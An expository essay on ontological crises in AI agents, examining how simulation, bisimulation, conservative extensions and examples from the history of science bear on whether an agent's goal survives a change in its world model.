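Armstrong says it is easy to construct examples in which extrapolation fails because there are too many options and a wrong choice does too much harm. The wrong candidate may also fit the training data best. If designers train a system on videos of happy people, the goal of producing such videos fits the data perfectly, better than the goal of making people happy. Armstrong believes, but has not proved, that the designers could rule out the first goal fairly easily and that human happiness would be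 the next strongest candidate, far ahead of something like stock prices.

His favourite example of success comes from politics. The declaration that "all men are created equal" led, through a long series of arguments, to votes for women, which its writers did not intend. The example shows that a value can develop a long way without being lost. But we call the result a success partly because we hold the later values ourselves, and an agent going through such a change could likewise call the result a success whatever values it ended up with.

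### The missing test

Anyone with two finite models can check whether one simulates the other, without knowing what the agent wants. If we drop the simulation requirement, we need another way to tell a good translation from a bad one.

The obvious test for a map between the models is whether it agrees with the old model on familiar cases. This rules out the map that assigns the desired temperature to every quantum state. But it doesn't distinguish the face from the word in the benchmark, because they agree on every familiar case, or caloric from the motion of particles, because they agree wherever the caloric theory worked. Someone who knows the purpose of the goal can choose between such concepts, provided that they understand the new model and the agent can still identify that person in it.

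Natural latents provide a test that an agent can apply even before it has a new model, but only for concepts whose evidence continues to fit together. For other concepts, Armstrong thinks the question is mainly experimental, and that researchers should try different methods of extrapolation and see which ones fail. People can tell whether a method has failed on pictures of faces by looking at them, but to judge this for an agent that has just replaced its model of physics, researchers would already need to know what the agent's old goal means in the new model's terms.

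## When science contradicts the earlier model

The longer corridor differs from the agent's earlier model by a single place. A scientific revolution can contradict an earlier model almost everywhere, though often only slightly, and may do away with the things that model was about. Armstrong designed a way of comparing models partly for such changes. He notes that physicists adopted relativity because they found that it nearly agrees with Newtonian mechanics at low energies and is more accurate where the two differ, not because they had found a single reality that both theories consistently described.

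### Generalised models

Each of Armstrong's generalised models consists of a set of features and a probability distribution over possible worlds. A feature can be any quantity, such as the pressure of a gas, and a world specifies the values of all the features. The probabilities express the model's laws. In one of his examples, pressure and volume are whole numbers from 1 to 4, and temperature is their product. The model spreads its probability equally over the 16 combinations that obey this law. A temperature of 7 therefore has zero probability, and if the pressure is 3 and the temperature is 12, the volume must be 4.

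These models don't need actions or time steps, so Armstrong compares whole worlds where simulation compares steps. He starts with a relation r that pairs old worlds with new ones. For a set A of old worlds, r(A) is the set of all their new counterparts. For a set B of new worlds, r⁻¹(B) is the set of all their old counterparts. If P gives the old probabilities and P\* the new ones, the relation preserves probability when two inequalities hold:

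- P(A) ≤ P\*(r(A)) for every set A of old worlds;
- P\*(B) ≤ P(r⁻¹(B)) for every set B of new worlds.

The first inequality ensures that the new counterparts have at least as much probability as the old worlds, so it resembles O ≼ N. The second ensures the reverse, so it resembles N ≼ O. When both hold, one can build a joint model that gives a probability to each pair and contains both original models, much like the table of weights that defines probabilistic simulation.

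As with probabilistic simulation, the direction makes no difference if the probabilities in each model add up to 1. Suppose the first inequality holds, and take any set B of new worlds. Let A be the set of old worlds that have no counterpart in B. Then r(A) does not overlap with B, so P(A) ≤ P\*(r(A)) ≤ 1 − P\*(B). The old worlds outside A are exactly r⁻¹(B), so P(r⁻¹(B)) = 1 − P(A) ≥ P\*(B), which is the second inequality. The same argument works in reverse. The two conditions can differ only because Armstrong also allows totals other than 1. For example, if an agent deletes the world in which the lamp is off without raising the probability of the others, the second inequality holds but the first does not.

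His weaker conditions ignore the amounts and ask only which worlds have counterparts. He illustrates them with four kinds of change:

- a coarsening merges several old worlds into one;
- a refinement divides one old world into several;
- an inclusion adds worlds;
- a restriction removes them.

If every world has positive probability, every world in both models has a counterpart after a coarsening or refinement. An inclusion leaves a new world without a counterpart, and a restriction leaves an old world without one. Requiring a counterpart for every old world therefore forbids restrictions, as O ≼ N does, and requiring one for every new world forbids inclusions, as N ≼ O does.

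Armstrong measures how badly a relation fails by changing the probabilities in both models until the relation preserves them, then adding up the sizes of the changes. The distance L(r) is the smallest possible total. Suppose the old model has two worlds with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the new model has three, with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The relation pairs the first world with the first and the second with the second, and the third new world has no counterpart. One way to reach the smallest total is to leave the old model alone and move 0.2 from the third new world to the second. This changes two probabilities by 0.2 each, so L(r) = 0.4.

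The result depends heavily on which worlds the relation pairs. If it also paired the third new world with the second old one, the distance would be zero, because the old 0.5 would divide into 0.3 and 0.2. An agent could therefore remove a contradiction by declaring the new world a version of an old one. A relation that paired every old world with every new one would give a distance of zero for any two models whose probabilities add up to 1. The distance is also the same in both directions, so it doesn't distinguish discovering a possibility from ruling one out.

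A category theorist who examined the framework concluded that nobody has yet identified the right class of relations. A relation either pairs two worlds or doesn't, but the laws in these models are probabilistic, so a single relation is compatible with many joint models. The critic suggests replacing the relation with a joint distribution from which both models can be recovered. A harder problem is that when the models disagree about the world, it is unclear what it means for a world in one to be compatible with a world in the other. Even ordinary Bayesian learning fails all of Armstrong's conditions from old to new, because it removes worlds. Some of the conditions also require individual worlds to have positive probability, which excludes models in which a quantity such as velocity varies continuously, since each exact value then has a probability of zero.

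### Changes of detail and changes of content

Pärnpuu separates changes in a model's level of detail from changes in the content of its concepts. The step from water molecules to hydrogen and oxygen atoms is a change of detail. A "bridge law" that identifies each molecule with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom carries over any goal about water. A concept such as pain is harder to carry over, because many different brain states can produce pain and no single identification covers them all. The move from Newton to Einstein is a change of content, because the word "mass" stays but the concept changes. Pärnpuu argues that neither logic nor further observation can connect the two concepts of mass, and that the agent would need some understanding of the theories behind them.

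A new model can contradict the old one even when the concepts stay the same. Paul Feyerabend's *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962) examines a standard example of a new theory explaining an old one. In Galileo's physics, a body falling near the ground accelerates at a constant rate. In Newton's, gravity weakens with height, so the rate is never quite constant. At 100 metres, it is about 3 parts in 100,000 lower than on the ground. Newton's theory therefore implies a slightly different law that contradicts Galileo's, although the difference was too small to detect in the experiments that supported Galileo's law.

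Feyerabend expected such contradictions to be normal. Every measurement has a margin of error, and every general theory goes beyond the measurements, so theories that contradict each other can fit the same evidence. He anticipated the objection that an explanation need only be approximate. He thought people who make this objection abandon the requirement that the old law follow from the new theory, and that "approximately" is too vague to replace it.

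His discussion of temperature gives a case where simulation fails in only one direction. In classical thermodynamics, heat never flows unaided from a colder body to a hotter one. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, allows this as a rare fluctuation. If we ignore probabilities and observe only which body warms up, the new model can match every step of the old one, but the old model can't match the fluctuation. The table compares this change with four others.

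| Change of theory | New simulates old | Old simulates new | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict to statistical law of heat | yes | no | heat flows from cold to hot |
| Newtonian to relativistic velocities | no | no | adding two speeds |
| One universal time to many clocks | no | no | comparing clocks after a journey |
| Phlogiston to oxygen | no | no | weighing a burnt metal |
| Ether, with its motion left open, to relativity | no | yes | the old model allows a result that never occurs |

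### Adding velocities

Suppose a ship passes a space station at 0.6c, where c is the speed of light, and fires a probe forward at 0.6c relative to itself. The station then measures the probe's speed. In Newtonian mechanics, velocities u and v in the same direction add up to u + v, so the answer is 1.2c. In relativity the sum is

(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²),

which gives 1.2c/1.36, or about 0.88c. Each model allows exactly one result and the results differ, so neither model simulates the other. If the relation pairs only identical readings, Armstrong's distance is 2, the largest possible value for models whose probabilities add up to 1. It would still be 2 if the Newtonian answer had been 0.89c, since the distance measures how much probability is in the wrong place and not how far off the prediction is.

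The models disagree about every pair of speeds above zero, but at everyday speeds the disagreement is tiny. If both velocities are 300 metres per second, the two answers differ by about one part in 10¹², or less than a billionth of a metre per second. With instruments accurate to one part in a million, the agent would not notice the difference until both velocities reached about 300 kilometres per second.

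This contradiction need not change what a goal means. Suppose the agent wants the station to record a probe moving faster than light. The plan with the ship succeeds in the old model, but no plan succeeds in the new one. The agent learns that it can't achieve its goal, but it still knows what would count as success, so it isn't in an ontological crisis. Even so, the new model would fail a simulation test.

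### Whose time counts

Suppose the agent's goal is to maximise pleasure over time, which its designers defined as intensity multiplied by duration. In the old model, the same time passes for everyone. In relativity, a traveller who leaves home at 0.8c, turns round quickly and returns at the same speed ages only √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times as much as people at home, so she ages three years while they age five. If she enjoys the whole trip at an intensity of 1, it is worth 3 by her clock and 5 by the clock at home.

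The old goal doesn't determine which clock to use, because in the old model the two clocks always agree. An observer on a passing ship would measure another duration, so there are more than two candidates.

The choice would greatly affect the agent's behaviour. A happy person who lives for 80 years by her own clock while travelling at 0.8c lives for 133 years by clocks at home. An agent that counts time at home would therefore want to send happy people away at high speed. An agent that counts each person's own time would count her whole life as 80 years at any speed, but a traveller has had less pleasure than people at home by the time she returns. If that agent were concerned with the next five years at home, it would want happy people to stay where they are. Armstrong mentions both accelerating happy people and forbidding them to move as ways this crisis could end.

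Neither model simulates the other here, because in the old model the clocks agree when the traveller returns, and in the new one they disagree after any journey, however slow. After a ten-hour flight at 300 metres per second, the traveller's clock is behind by about 18 billionths of a second, leaving aside the effect of gravity. A designer who tested the goal on ordinary journeys would not have discovered that it was ambiguous.

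### Phlogiston and the ether

In other cases, the thing a goal was about turns out not to exist. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston, and that a candle in a sealed jar went out because the air could absorb no more of it. In the theory that replaced this one, the candle goes out because it has used up the oxygen. An agent that only watches candles can pair air full of phlogiston with air short of oxygen, and each model can then match the other's steps. The match fails when the agent burns a metal and weighs the result. If burning releases a substance, the remains should be lighter, but they are heavier. Some defenders of phlogiston suggested that it had negative weight.

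Even where the pairing works, it suits some goals better than others. An agent with the goal of keeping phlogiston out of a room could switch to keeping the room supplied with oxygen, which is probably what its designers wanted. An agent with the goal of collecting phlogiston would start removing oxygen from jars, and it is hard to see why anyone would still want that. Pärnpuu gives the more extreme example of an agent built in the Middle Ages to fight disease by eradicating witches. If it also measures the level of disease, it may notice that its work has no effect, but no bridge law connects witches to bacteria.

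The ether was the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. They looked for the Earth's motion through it by comparing the speed of light in different directions. If the old model leaves open whether the Earth drags the ether along, the experiment may or may not show a difference. In relativity it never shows one. For this experiment, the old model can then simulate the new one, but the new model can't simulate the old one because it doesn't allow a difference. If the old model instead ruled out any dragging, it would predict a difference with certainty, and neither model would simulate the other.

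In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) uses the ether to show how much of an old theory's content can be lost even when some of its equations survive. He argues that an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory gives a value to every variable in the old one, and these values are the same as or very close to the old ones under suitable conditions. Ether physicists made claims about the ether's density and fine structure. Relativity cannot give values to these because it contains no ether. An agent with a goal about the ether's density could not translate that goal into relativity, even at low speeds.

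Laudan lists a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, referred to nothing. Among other things, these theories posited phlogiston, two kinds of ether, the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, the caloric fluid and the vital forces of physiology. He estimates that for every highly successful past theory whose terms do refer, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not. He was arguing against the view that science succeeds because its theories are approximately true and preserve what their predecessors were about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, the debate is partly about whether scientists abandon theories whole or some parts tend to survive.

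Defenders of that view often reply that it applies only to "mature" sciences. Laudan answers that they usually define a mature science as one whose theories preserve their predecessors, which makes the claim true by definition. Limiting the view to mature sciences would also do little to help an agent's designers, who would have to know in advance that no later discovery will remove what the agent's goal is about. Laudan also says that requiring preservation would have harmed science, because scientists who insisted that new theories contain old ones as limiting cases would have rejected both relativity and statistical mechanics.

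### Agreement within a limited domain

None of the five changes satisfies an exact requirement in both directions, and three fail in both. The obvious repair, in the spirit of Post's correspondence principle, is to require agreement only where the old theory worked, and only within a tolerance. Newtonian and relativistic velocities pass this test at low speeds, and so do the clocks. Phlogiston passes if we consider only candles in jars.

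Philosophers and physicists describe this kind of agreement in opposite directions, as Thomas Nickles pointed out in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains that, for philosophers, the old theory reduces to the new one when its laws follow from the new one's. For physicists, the new theory reduces to the old one when its equations turn into the old equations as some quantity approaches zero. In relativity, for example, the momentum of a body is

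p = m₀v / √(1 − v²/c²),

where m₀ is the body's mass at rest. As v/c approaches zero, this becomes the Newtonian m₀v. A physicist would therefore say that relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics, and a philosopher would say the reverse. The disagreement over words doesn't settle which model should simulate the other. At low speeds each can nearly match the other's steps, and at high speeds neither can.

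The new theory has to allow the limit. Laudan notes that some textbooks recover Newtonian mechanics by letting the speed of light go to infinity, although that speed is constant in relativity. Letting the speed of a moving body shrink instead avoids the contradiction.

Restricting the domain is a problem for an agent that acts, because its actions can take it outside the domain. Suppose a probe starts at rest relative to the station and fires its engine repeatedly, with each burn adding 300 metres per second relative to how the probe was moving just before it. Newtonian mechanics and relativity give almost the same speed after the first few burns. After a million burns, the probe moves slightly faster than light according to Newtonian mechanics and at about 0.76c according to relativity. A simulation has to match every step the agent can reach, so the restricted simulation holds only if we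 also forbid the burns that would take the probe out of the domain.

Simulation is also no longer transitive once a tolerance is allowed. If each model matches its predecessor only to within one part in a million, the tenth revision may differ from the original by ten parts in a million. When every world in each model has a counterpart in the next, Armstrong's distance across two changes is at most the sum of the separate distances, which limits this drift.

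Some theories don't approach their predecessors smoothly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the equation εx² + x − 9 = 0. For any small positive ε it has two solutions, but when ε is exactly zero it has only one, x = 9. As ε shrinks, the other solution becomes an ever larger negative number. The wave theory of light and the older ray theory are related in a similar way. They should agree when the wavelength is very short, but where many rays come to a focus, as in a rainbow, the ray theory gives an infinite brightness, while the wave theory gives a finite one for any wavelength above zero. A domain in which the two theories agree has to leave out such places, which is a problem if the agent's goal concerns how bright they are.

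### Correcting the old theory first

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Schaffner tried to keep strict derivation by requiring the new theory to imply a corrected version of the old theory rather than the old theory itself. The derivation uses bridge laws where the vocabularies differ. The corrected version must predict more accurately than the original, show why the original was wrong and why it worked as well as it did, and bear a "strong analogy" to it. In Schaffner's main example, Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism to derive slightly modified forms of Fresnel's earlier laws for reflected and refracted light.

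For an agent, this divides the change of model into two steps, from O to the corrected model O\*, and from O\* to the new model N. O\* follows from N, so a suitably restricted part of N can simulate it exactly. The contradiction is now between O and O\*, which need only be strongly analogous. The correction helps if going from O to O\* doesn't change what the goal means. For example, correcting Galileo's law of falling bodies changes the rate of fall, but not what it means for a stone to land softly.

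With the clocks, the problem reappears in the first step. We can correct the old model by adding terms to its account of a traveller's time. If T is the time at home, the traveller's own time is

T(1 − ½(v/c)² − ⅛(v/c)⁴ − …).

For the five-year journey at 0.8c, the first correction gives 3.4 years and the first two together give about 3.1, approaching the true answer of 3. But even the first correction makes the traveller's time differ from the time at home, so the agent has to decide which one its goal refers to before it can state the goal in O\* or N.

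The method fails in cases like phlogiston. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the oxygen theory as replacing the phlogiston theory, not keeping it as a useful approximation. Under an older account by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, such a change could still count as a reduction, because the new theory only has to explain the observations that the old one explained, and explain them more systematically. That is enough for an agent that only makes predictions. But without a link between the structures of the two theories, the agent has no way to carry over a goal about one of the old theory's objects.

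### Verdicts that every reading shares

Feyerabend had argued that classical and relativistic mass are different things even where measurements of them agree. Classical mass belongs to a body in itself, while relativistic mass depends on the frame of reference. In 1973, Hartry Field agreed that no single quantity in relativity does everything Newton's mass did, but he identified two candidates, rest mass and relativistic mass. "Mass is the same in every frame" is true only of rest mass, and "momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, which grows with speed.

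Field proposed that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both relativistic mass and rest mass. A statement containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false. This explains how Newton could say many true things about mass even though the word had no single referent.

The idea suggests a cautious way to handle goals. Suppose an agent must not launch anything with a mass above 1.5 kilograms, and wants to send off a probe at 0.8c, where relativistic mass is 5/3 of rest mass. The limit could apply to either kind of mass. A probe with a rest mass of 2 kilograms breaks the limit on both readings, and one of 0.8 kilograms stays within it on both. A probe with a rest mass of 1 kilogram is allowed if rest mass counts but not if relativistic mass does, since that is about 1.67 kilograms. The agent can follow the limit where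 the two readings agree and ask its designers where they differ.

The rule works only if the new theory contains at least one candidate. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam, whose views Laudan discusses, held that a term refers if something real approximately fits the theory's description of it. By this standard, Newton's "mass" refers, but "phlogiston" and "ether" don't. An agent that collects phlogiston has no readings to compare, so the rule gives it nothing to do.

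Applied to pleasure over time, the rule shows exactly how much the old goal leaves open. Five years at home at an intensity of 1 are worth 5. A journey at 0.8c that lasts five years by the clock at home lasts three by the traveller's, so if her pleasure has intensity k, the journey is worth 5k by the home clock and 3k by her own. It is better than staying on both readings if k is above 5/3 and worse on both if k is below 1. Between those values, it is better by the home clock but worse by hers. For a journey at 300 metres per second, this disputed range runs only from 1 to about 1.0000000000005, so the old goal still settles practically every choice that anyone faced when it was written.

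The move to relativity would therefore pass a test restricted to low speeds whichever clock the agent chose, because the two choices agree at those speeds. They differ only in the new, high-speed cases, and an agent that maximises pleasure has a reason to create such cases if they would produce more of it. At 0.99c the disputed range runs from 1 to about 7. The faster the journeys an agent can arrange, the more of its decisions depend on which clock it uses, which the old goal doesn't specify.

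## Whether passing a simulation test shows that values are conserved

Passing a simulation test doesn't always settle what a goal means in the new model, as the choice between clocks shows. Logicians have a stricter standard, called conservative extension, and they know exactly how it relates to simulation.

### Conservative extensions

A theory T₂ is a conservative extension of a theory T₁ if it contains T₁ and has no new consequences in T₁'s own vocabulary. Suppose T₁ is a small theory about families that uses the words "parent" and "male". Adding the definition "a father is a male parent" gives a conservative extension. If T₁ doesn't imply a claim in the old words, then some possible family satisfies T₁ and makes the claim false. Applying the word "father" to that family's male parents makes the definition true and leaves the claim false, so the larger theory doesn't imply the claim either.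 If we also add "every parent is a father", the extension is no longer conservative, because it implies that every parent is male, which T₁ doesn't imply.

*Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2016) surveys this idea for description logics, which are formal languages for defining concepts. People use them to write large technical vocabularies, such as the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT, which has more than 300,000 concept names. Someone who adds 50 names to it wants to be sure that unrelated terms keep their meaning.

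Whether an extension is conservative depends on the language. The weak language EL can combine concepts with "and" and describe a thing as linked to at least one thing of some kind, as in "a parent with a child who is a doctor". The richer language ALC adds "not", "or" and "only", so it can also express "a parent whose children are all doctors".

One of the survey's examples starts from three statements: every human eats something, every plant grows in some area, and everything vegetarian is healthy. Two further statements introduce the word "food": every human eats some food, and any food that is a plant is vegetarian. Together, the five statements imply that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. This claim uses only the old words but does not follow from the first three statements, so the extension is not conservative in ALC. The extension is conservative in EL, which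 cannot express "only".

### Matching the relation to the goal

Conservative extensions can be described in terms of simulations between structures, which are sets of objects with labels on the objects and links between them. A world model is a structure whose objects are states, whose labels are observations and whose links are actions. If T₂ contains T₁, then T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁ exactly when every object in every structure that satisfies T₁ has a matching object in some structure that satisfies T₂. For EL, two objects match if each simulates the other. For ALC, they match if they are bisimilar. Both comparisons use only the old vocabulary.

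EL needs simulation in both directions because its statements have the form "every C is a D". An exception is an object that is a C but not a D. Simulation in one direction ensures that the object's partner is also a C, and simulation in the other ensures that the partner is not a D, since otherwise the original object would be a D too. The partner is therefore an exception in the larger theory.

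Simulation for EL is looser about labels than the definition used so far, because the partner must have all of the object's labels but may also have others. Suppose that in the old model a press always leads to a state labelled "lit", while in the new one it can also lead to a state with no label. Under the looser rule, each model simulates the other, and the EL statement that a press can light the lamp is true in both. ALC can also express that a press always lights the lamp, which is true only in the old model. The EL relation is therefore enough for a goal that depends only on whether light is possible, but a goal that requires a guarantee needs the ALC relation.

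Neither language can express quantity. A box linked to one diamond is bisimilar to a box linked to ten diamonds with the same labels. This would be a serious flaw in a test for an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible. Logicians deal with this by adding conditions to bisimulation as they enrich the language. In *On Bisimulations for Description Logics*, Divroodi and Nguyen (2011) give conditions for counting, following links backwards and naming individual objects, among other things, and prove that the conditions still work in any combination.

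Designers have to check what the goal can express before they choose a relation. A more expressive goal also makes the comparison harder. For whole theories, deciding whether an extension is conservative can take exponential time in EL and doubly exponential time in ALC. If ALC is extended with counting, backward links and names, no algorithm can always decide it. Comparing two finite structures is much faster, which is one reason to apply simulation directly to world models.

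The analogy with logic has limits. A conservative extension contains the old theory and so cannot contradict it, but many scientific changes contradict the old theory. A conservative extension also conserves what follows from a theory, whereas an agent needs to conserve a ranking of outcomes.

### The argument for a simulation test

Someone who relies on a simulation test could argue from four premises:

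- the old and new models stand in the required relation;
- related states agree on everything the goal depends on;
- the relation determines which old state each new state takes its value from;
- the goal is of a kind that this direction of simulation preserves.

If all four premises hold, the agent's values carry over, at least to new states that have a counterpart. But the test checks only one premise, that the relation exists. The other three need separate support, and the test is unsound if a change can pass it while one of them is false.

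### Successors that pass too easily

A new model simulates every old one if the agent may start anywhere and any action can lead to any observation, even if the new model has only one state for each observation. An unplugged lamp and a burnt-out one both look off, so a model with one state per observation represents them with the same state. The change satisfies O ≼ N, but the agent's goals can no longer include a preference between the two lamps.

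In the opposite direction, O simulates a model with only the "waiting" state and no steps, in which an agent that wants light can never get any.

A defender of the simulation test can require a bisimulation, since neither of these models is bisimilar to the original lamp. This is a better defence than saying that no sensible agent would adopt either model because both predict badly. That reply is fair for the extreme cases, since a simulation test is not supposed to replace evidence, but it is weaker against a model that is only somewhat too vague, which an agent with few observations may be unable to rule out.

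Two-way tests can also be too easy to pass if there are few limits on the translation. Researchers have met this problem when explaining neural networks. They often map a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm, then check that changing those states has the effect the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as necessary. In one experiment, they found perfect maps for language models with random weights, which could not do the algorithm's task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the philosophical consequence that, without limits on the map, every network implements every algorithm.

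Simulation is harder to satisfy than this because it requires actions and observations to match, but it does not require a match in things the agent cannot observe.

### Diamonds and glass

Suppose an agent wants diamonds, and its old model includes a diamond in a vault. The agent then adopts a simpler theory of how the object formed, which implies that it is glass. No action available to the agent would reveal the difference. The two models allow the same steps with the same probabilities and observations, so pairing the diamond with the glass gives a bisimulation. If the agent copies its values across this relation, it will value the glass as it valued the diamond.

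The paired states look the same to the agent but differ in something its goal depends on. We could repair the test by labelling states with whatever the goal depends on, and requiring paired states to have the same labels as well as the same observations. A state labelled "diamond" could then not be paired with one labelled "glass".

But someone has to label the new model's states, and deciding what counts as a diamond in that model was the original problem. If the agent copies each label from the state's old counterpart, the labels always agree and the extra condition rules nothing out. The labels have to come from a source other than the relation being tested.

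### The corridor and its mirror image

Even when the new model is an exact copy of the old one, the relation may not determine the translation. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of four places whose two ends look alike. It can only step forward or turn round, and it sees only whether there is a wall in front of it. A state consists of a place and a direction, and the robot may start in any of the eight states. The resemblance between the ends would not matter much in de Blanc's corridor, where the actions are "left" and "right", because moving left has different effects at the two ends.

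The obvious translation sends each state to itself. Another sends each state to its mirror image, so being at the left end facing right becomes being at the right end facing left. Stepping forward and turning round work the same way in the mirror image, and the walls appear at the same moments. Both translations are isomorphisms, so both pass every simulation test in either direction, with or without probabilities.

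Suppose the robot wants to be at the right end and believes it is at the left end. Under the obvious translation, it has three steps to go. Under the mirror image, the left end gets the value that the right end had, so the robot stays where it is. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states, so his criterion gives no basis for choosing between the two translations.

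His map may be random, so one possible compromise is to translate each end as either end with probability 0.5. Each end is then worth 0.5, and the robot still has no reason to leave the wrong end. The criterion also would not choose this compromise. It gives each of the exact translations a total of zero, but gives the mixture a positive total because the mixture makes results that are certain look uncertain. A search would end at one of the exact translations, and its random starting values could determine which.

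If the old and new models both contain the name "right end", and paired states must agree on whether it applies, the mirror image fails. The robot's beliefs about its present position could also rule out the mirror image, unless the robot considers both ends equally likely.

Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, found a similar reversal in problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Suppose treatment A cures 80 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 20 per cent. A translation that swaps the treatments, and also swaps "cured" with "still ill", reproduces every probability exactly but turns the better treatment into the worse one. "A cures 80 per cent" becomes "B leaves 80 per cent ill", which is true.

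Requiring the translation to keep outcomes in the same order, from worst to best, rules out this swap. But Zennaro and colleagues show that order is not enough for an agent that maximises expected reward. Suppose the outcomes are poor, fair and good, worth 0, 1 and 2. One action always gives a fair outcome, and another gives a good outcome with probability 0.4 and a poor one otherwise. The first has an expected reward of 1 and the second 0.8. If the new model keeps the same probabilities and order but values the outcomes at 0, 1 and 10, the second action's expected reward rises to 4 and it becomes the better choice. The labels therefore have to specify how much better one outcome is than another.

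### A line with ten times as many places

The corridor has two competing sets of counterparts, but a new state's value can still be in doubt when it has one obvious counterpart, as in an example by a reader of de Blanc's paper. An agent lives on a line of ten places, numbered 0 to 9, and each place is worth its number. The agent then learns that the line has a hundred places, with ten new places in each old one. To make the relation exact, suppose the agent sees only which tenth of the line it is in and moves ten new places at a time, or stays put if the move would take it off the line. Pairing each new place with the old place that contains it then gives a bisimulation.

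If the agent copies the old values, they form a staircase in which places 10 to 19 are all worth 1, places 20 to 29 are all worth 2, and so on. If the goal was meant to get the agent as far along the line as possible, a slope seems better. For example, place x could be worth x/10 − 0.45, which has the same average as the staircase over each block of ten places.

Suppose the agent can choose between place 19 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of place 10 and place 20. With the staircase, place 19 is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 1.5. With the slope, place 19 is worth 1.45 and the gamble is worth 1.05. The old model could not express this choice, so the old goal does not determine which option is better.

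A random translation map can smooth out the staircase in the middle of the line, but not at the end. For example, place 15 might translate as old place 1 or old place 2 with equal probability, and so be worth 1.5. But a random map can only average old values, so no new place can be worth more than 9. The last ten places can average 9 only if each is worth exactly 9, so that block stays flat.

The random map also does not preserve the exact relation. Place 15 looks like old place 1 but not like old place 2, so translating it partly as place 2 gives a false prediction of what the agent will see. If the map must be consistent with the bisimulation, place 15 has only one counterpart, so its translation cannot be random.

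### Why expected utility needs more

Plain simulation protects the best possible result in one direction and the worst in the other. An agent that maximises expected utility also needs to know the probability of each result, which even a bisimulation doesn't determine. Suppose the agent learns that a press lights the lamp one time in ten instead of three times in four. The possible results are the same and the models are bisimilar, but the value of a press falls from 0.75 to 0.1, so the candle, worth 0.7, is now the better choice.

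Researchers in reinforcement learning, who study how agents learn to choose actions from rewards, handle probabilities by measuring a distance between states. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, define such distances through a game. In the one-way version, a challenger chooses an action in the first state, and a matcher answers with an action in the second and decides how to pair up the possible results. The difference between the two rewards is added to a running total, which the challenger tries to raise and the matcher tries to keep low. Chance then selects one of the pairs of results, and play continues from there. The distance is the expected final total when both play as well as they can.

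They prove that the best value an agent can achieve from the first state exceeds the best value from the second by at most this distance. The one-way distance does not limit how far the first value can fall below the second. To bound the difference in both directions, they either take the larger of the two one-way distances or let the challenger choose, at every turn, which of the two states to act in.

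Suppose the old model offers the switch, worth 0.75 on average, and the candle, worth 0.7. The new model adds a torch worth 1. It matches both old actions exactly, so the distance from old to new is 0, and the agent can do at least as well as before. The distance from new to old is 0.25, because the closest match for the torch is the switch. The best value in the new model is therefore at most 0.25 higher than in the old one.

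These distances limit how much the best value can differ between the models, but the action that achieves it can still change. If the agent learns that the switch is worth 0.7 and the candle 0.75, the matcher can pair each action with the other with no difference in value. The distance is then 0 in both directions, although the agent's choice has reversed, which is reasonable because it wants light as much as before. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares two separate models and requires the same action in both, which gives a distance of 0.05 here. Both methods need a reward for every action in every state of the new model, and an agent in an ontological crisis does not yet have those rewards.

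### Changes that fail but conserve the goal

A test is complete only if every change that conserves the agent's values passes it. De Blanc's example shows that simulation tests are not complete. Neither the four-place corridor nor the five-place one simulates the other, because reaching the far end takes a different number of steps in each, yet the agent should plainly still go to the right end.

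The change from one universal time to many clocks also fails the simulation test in both directions, but in this case it is unclear what the old goal means in the new model. The test therefore gives the same result whether or not the goal's meaning is clear.

A looser relation does hold between the corridors if we let one step in either corridor match any number of steps in the other under the same action, including none. We pair the left ends with each other, the right ends with each other, and every interior place in one corridor with every interior place in the other. When an agent steps from the interior to the right end of one corridor, the agent in the other keeps moving right until it arrives too. When a step stays within the interior, the other agent can stay where it is. The same argument works for moves to the left, so this relation is a simulation in both directions.

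This relation pairs the right end only with the right end, so it carries the goal over correctly. It passes because it ignores the number of steps, which doesn't matter for this goal. The looser test would be unsound for an agent that has to reach the right end within three steps, since it would also accept a corridor with a thousand places. It also wouldn't help an agent whose goal was the third place, because it treats all interior places alike.

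Bisimulation can be too strict even for ALC, the language it was chosen to fit. Botoeva and colleagues compare a structure that contains a chain of every finite length with one that also contains an endless chain. The first is like a lamp that can stay lit for any finite number of hours, and the second is like a lamp that can also stay lit forever. ALC can't express any difference between the two structures, but they are not bisimilar. This happens only when an object has infinitely many links, so it doesn't affect finite world models.

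### Using the test as an alarm

A defender of simulation could accept all of this and still use the test as a warning. The agent would treat a failure as a reason to examine the change more closely, not as proof that the goal had been lost.

Description logics offer an example of how such an alarm could work. Botoeva and colleagues describe the "logical difference" between two versions of a vocabulary as the statements that follow from one version but not the other. For a simple class of EL theories, which includes many biomedical vocabularies, a tool called CEX can list the concept names that the differences affect. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the theories. An editor can then check those names instead of the whole vocabulary.

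An agent could likewise list the old states and steps that have no match in its new model. The list would be too long to be useful unless the agent compared the models only on the concepts in its goal. Logicians already limit their comparisons this way by first specifying which words matter.

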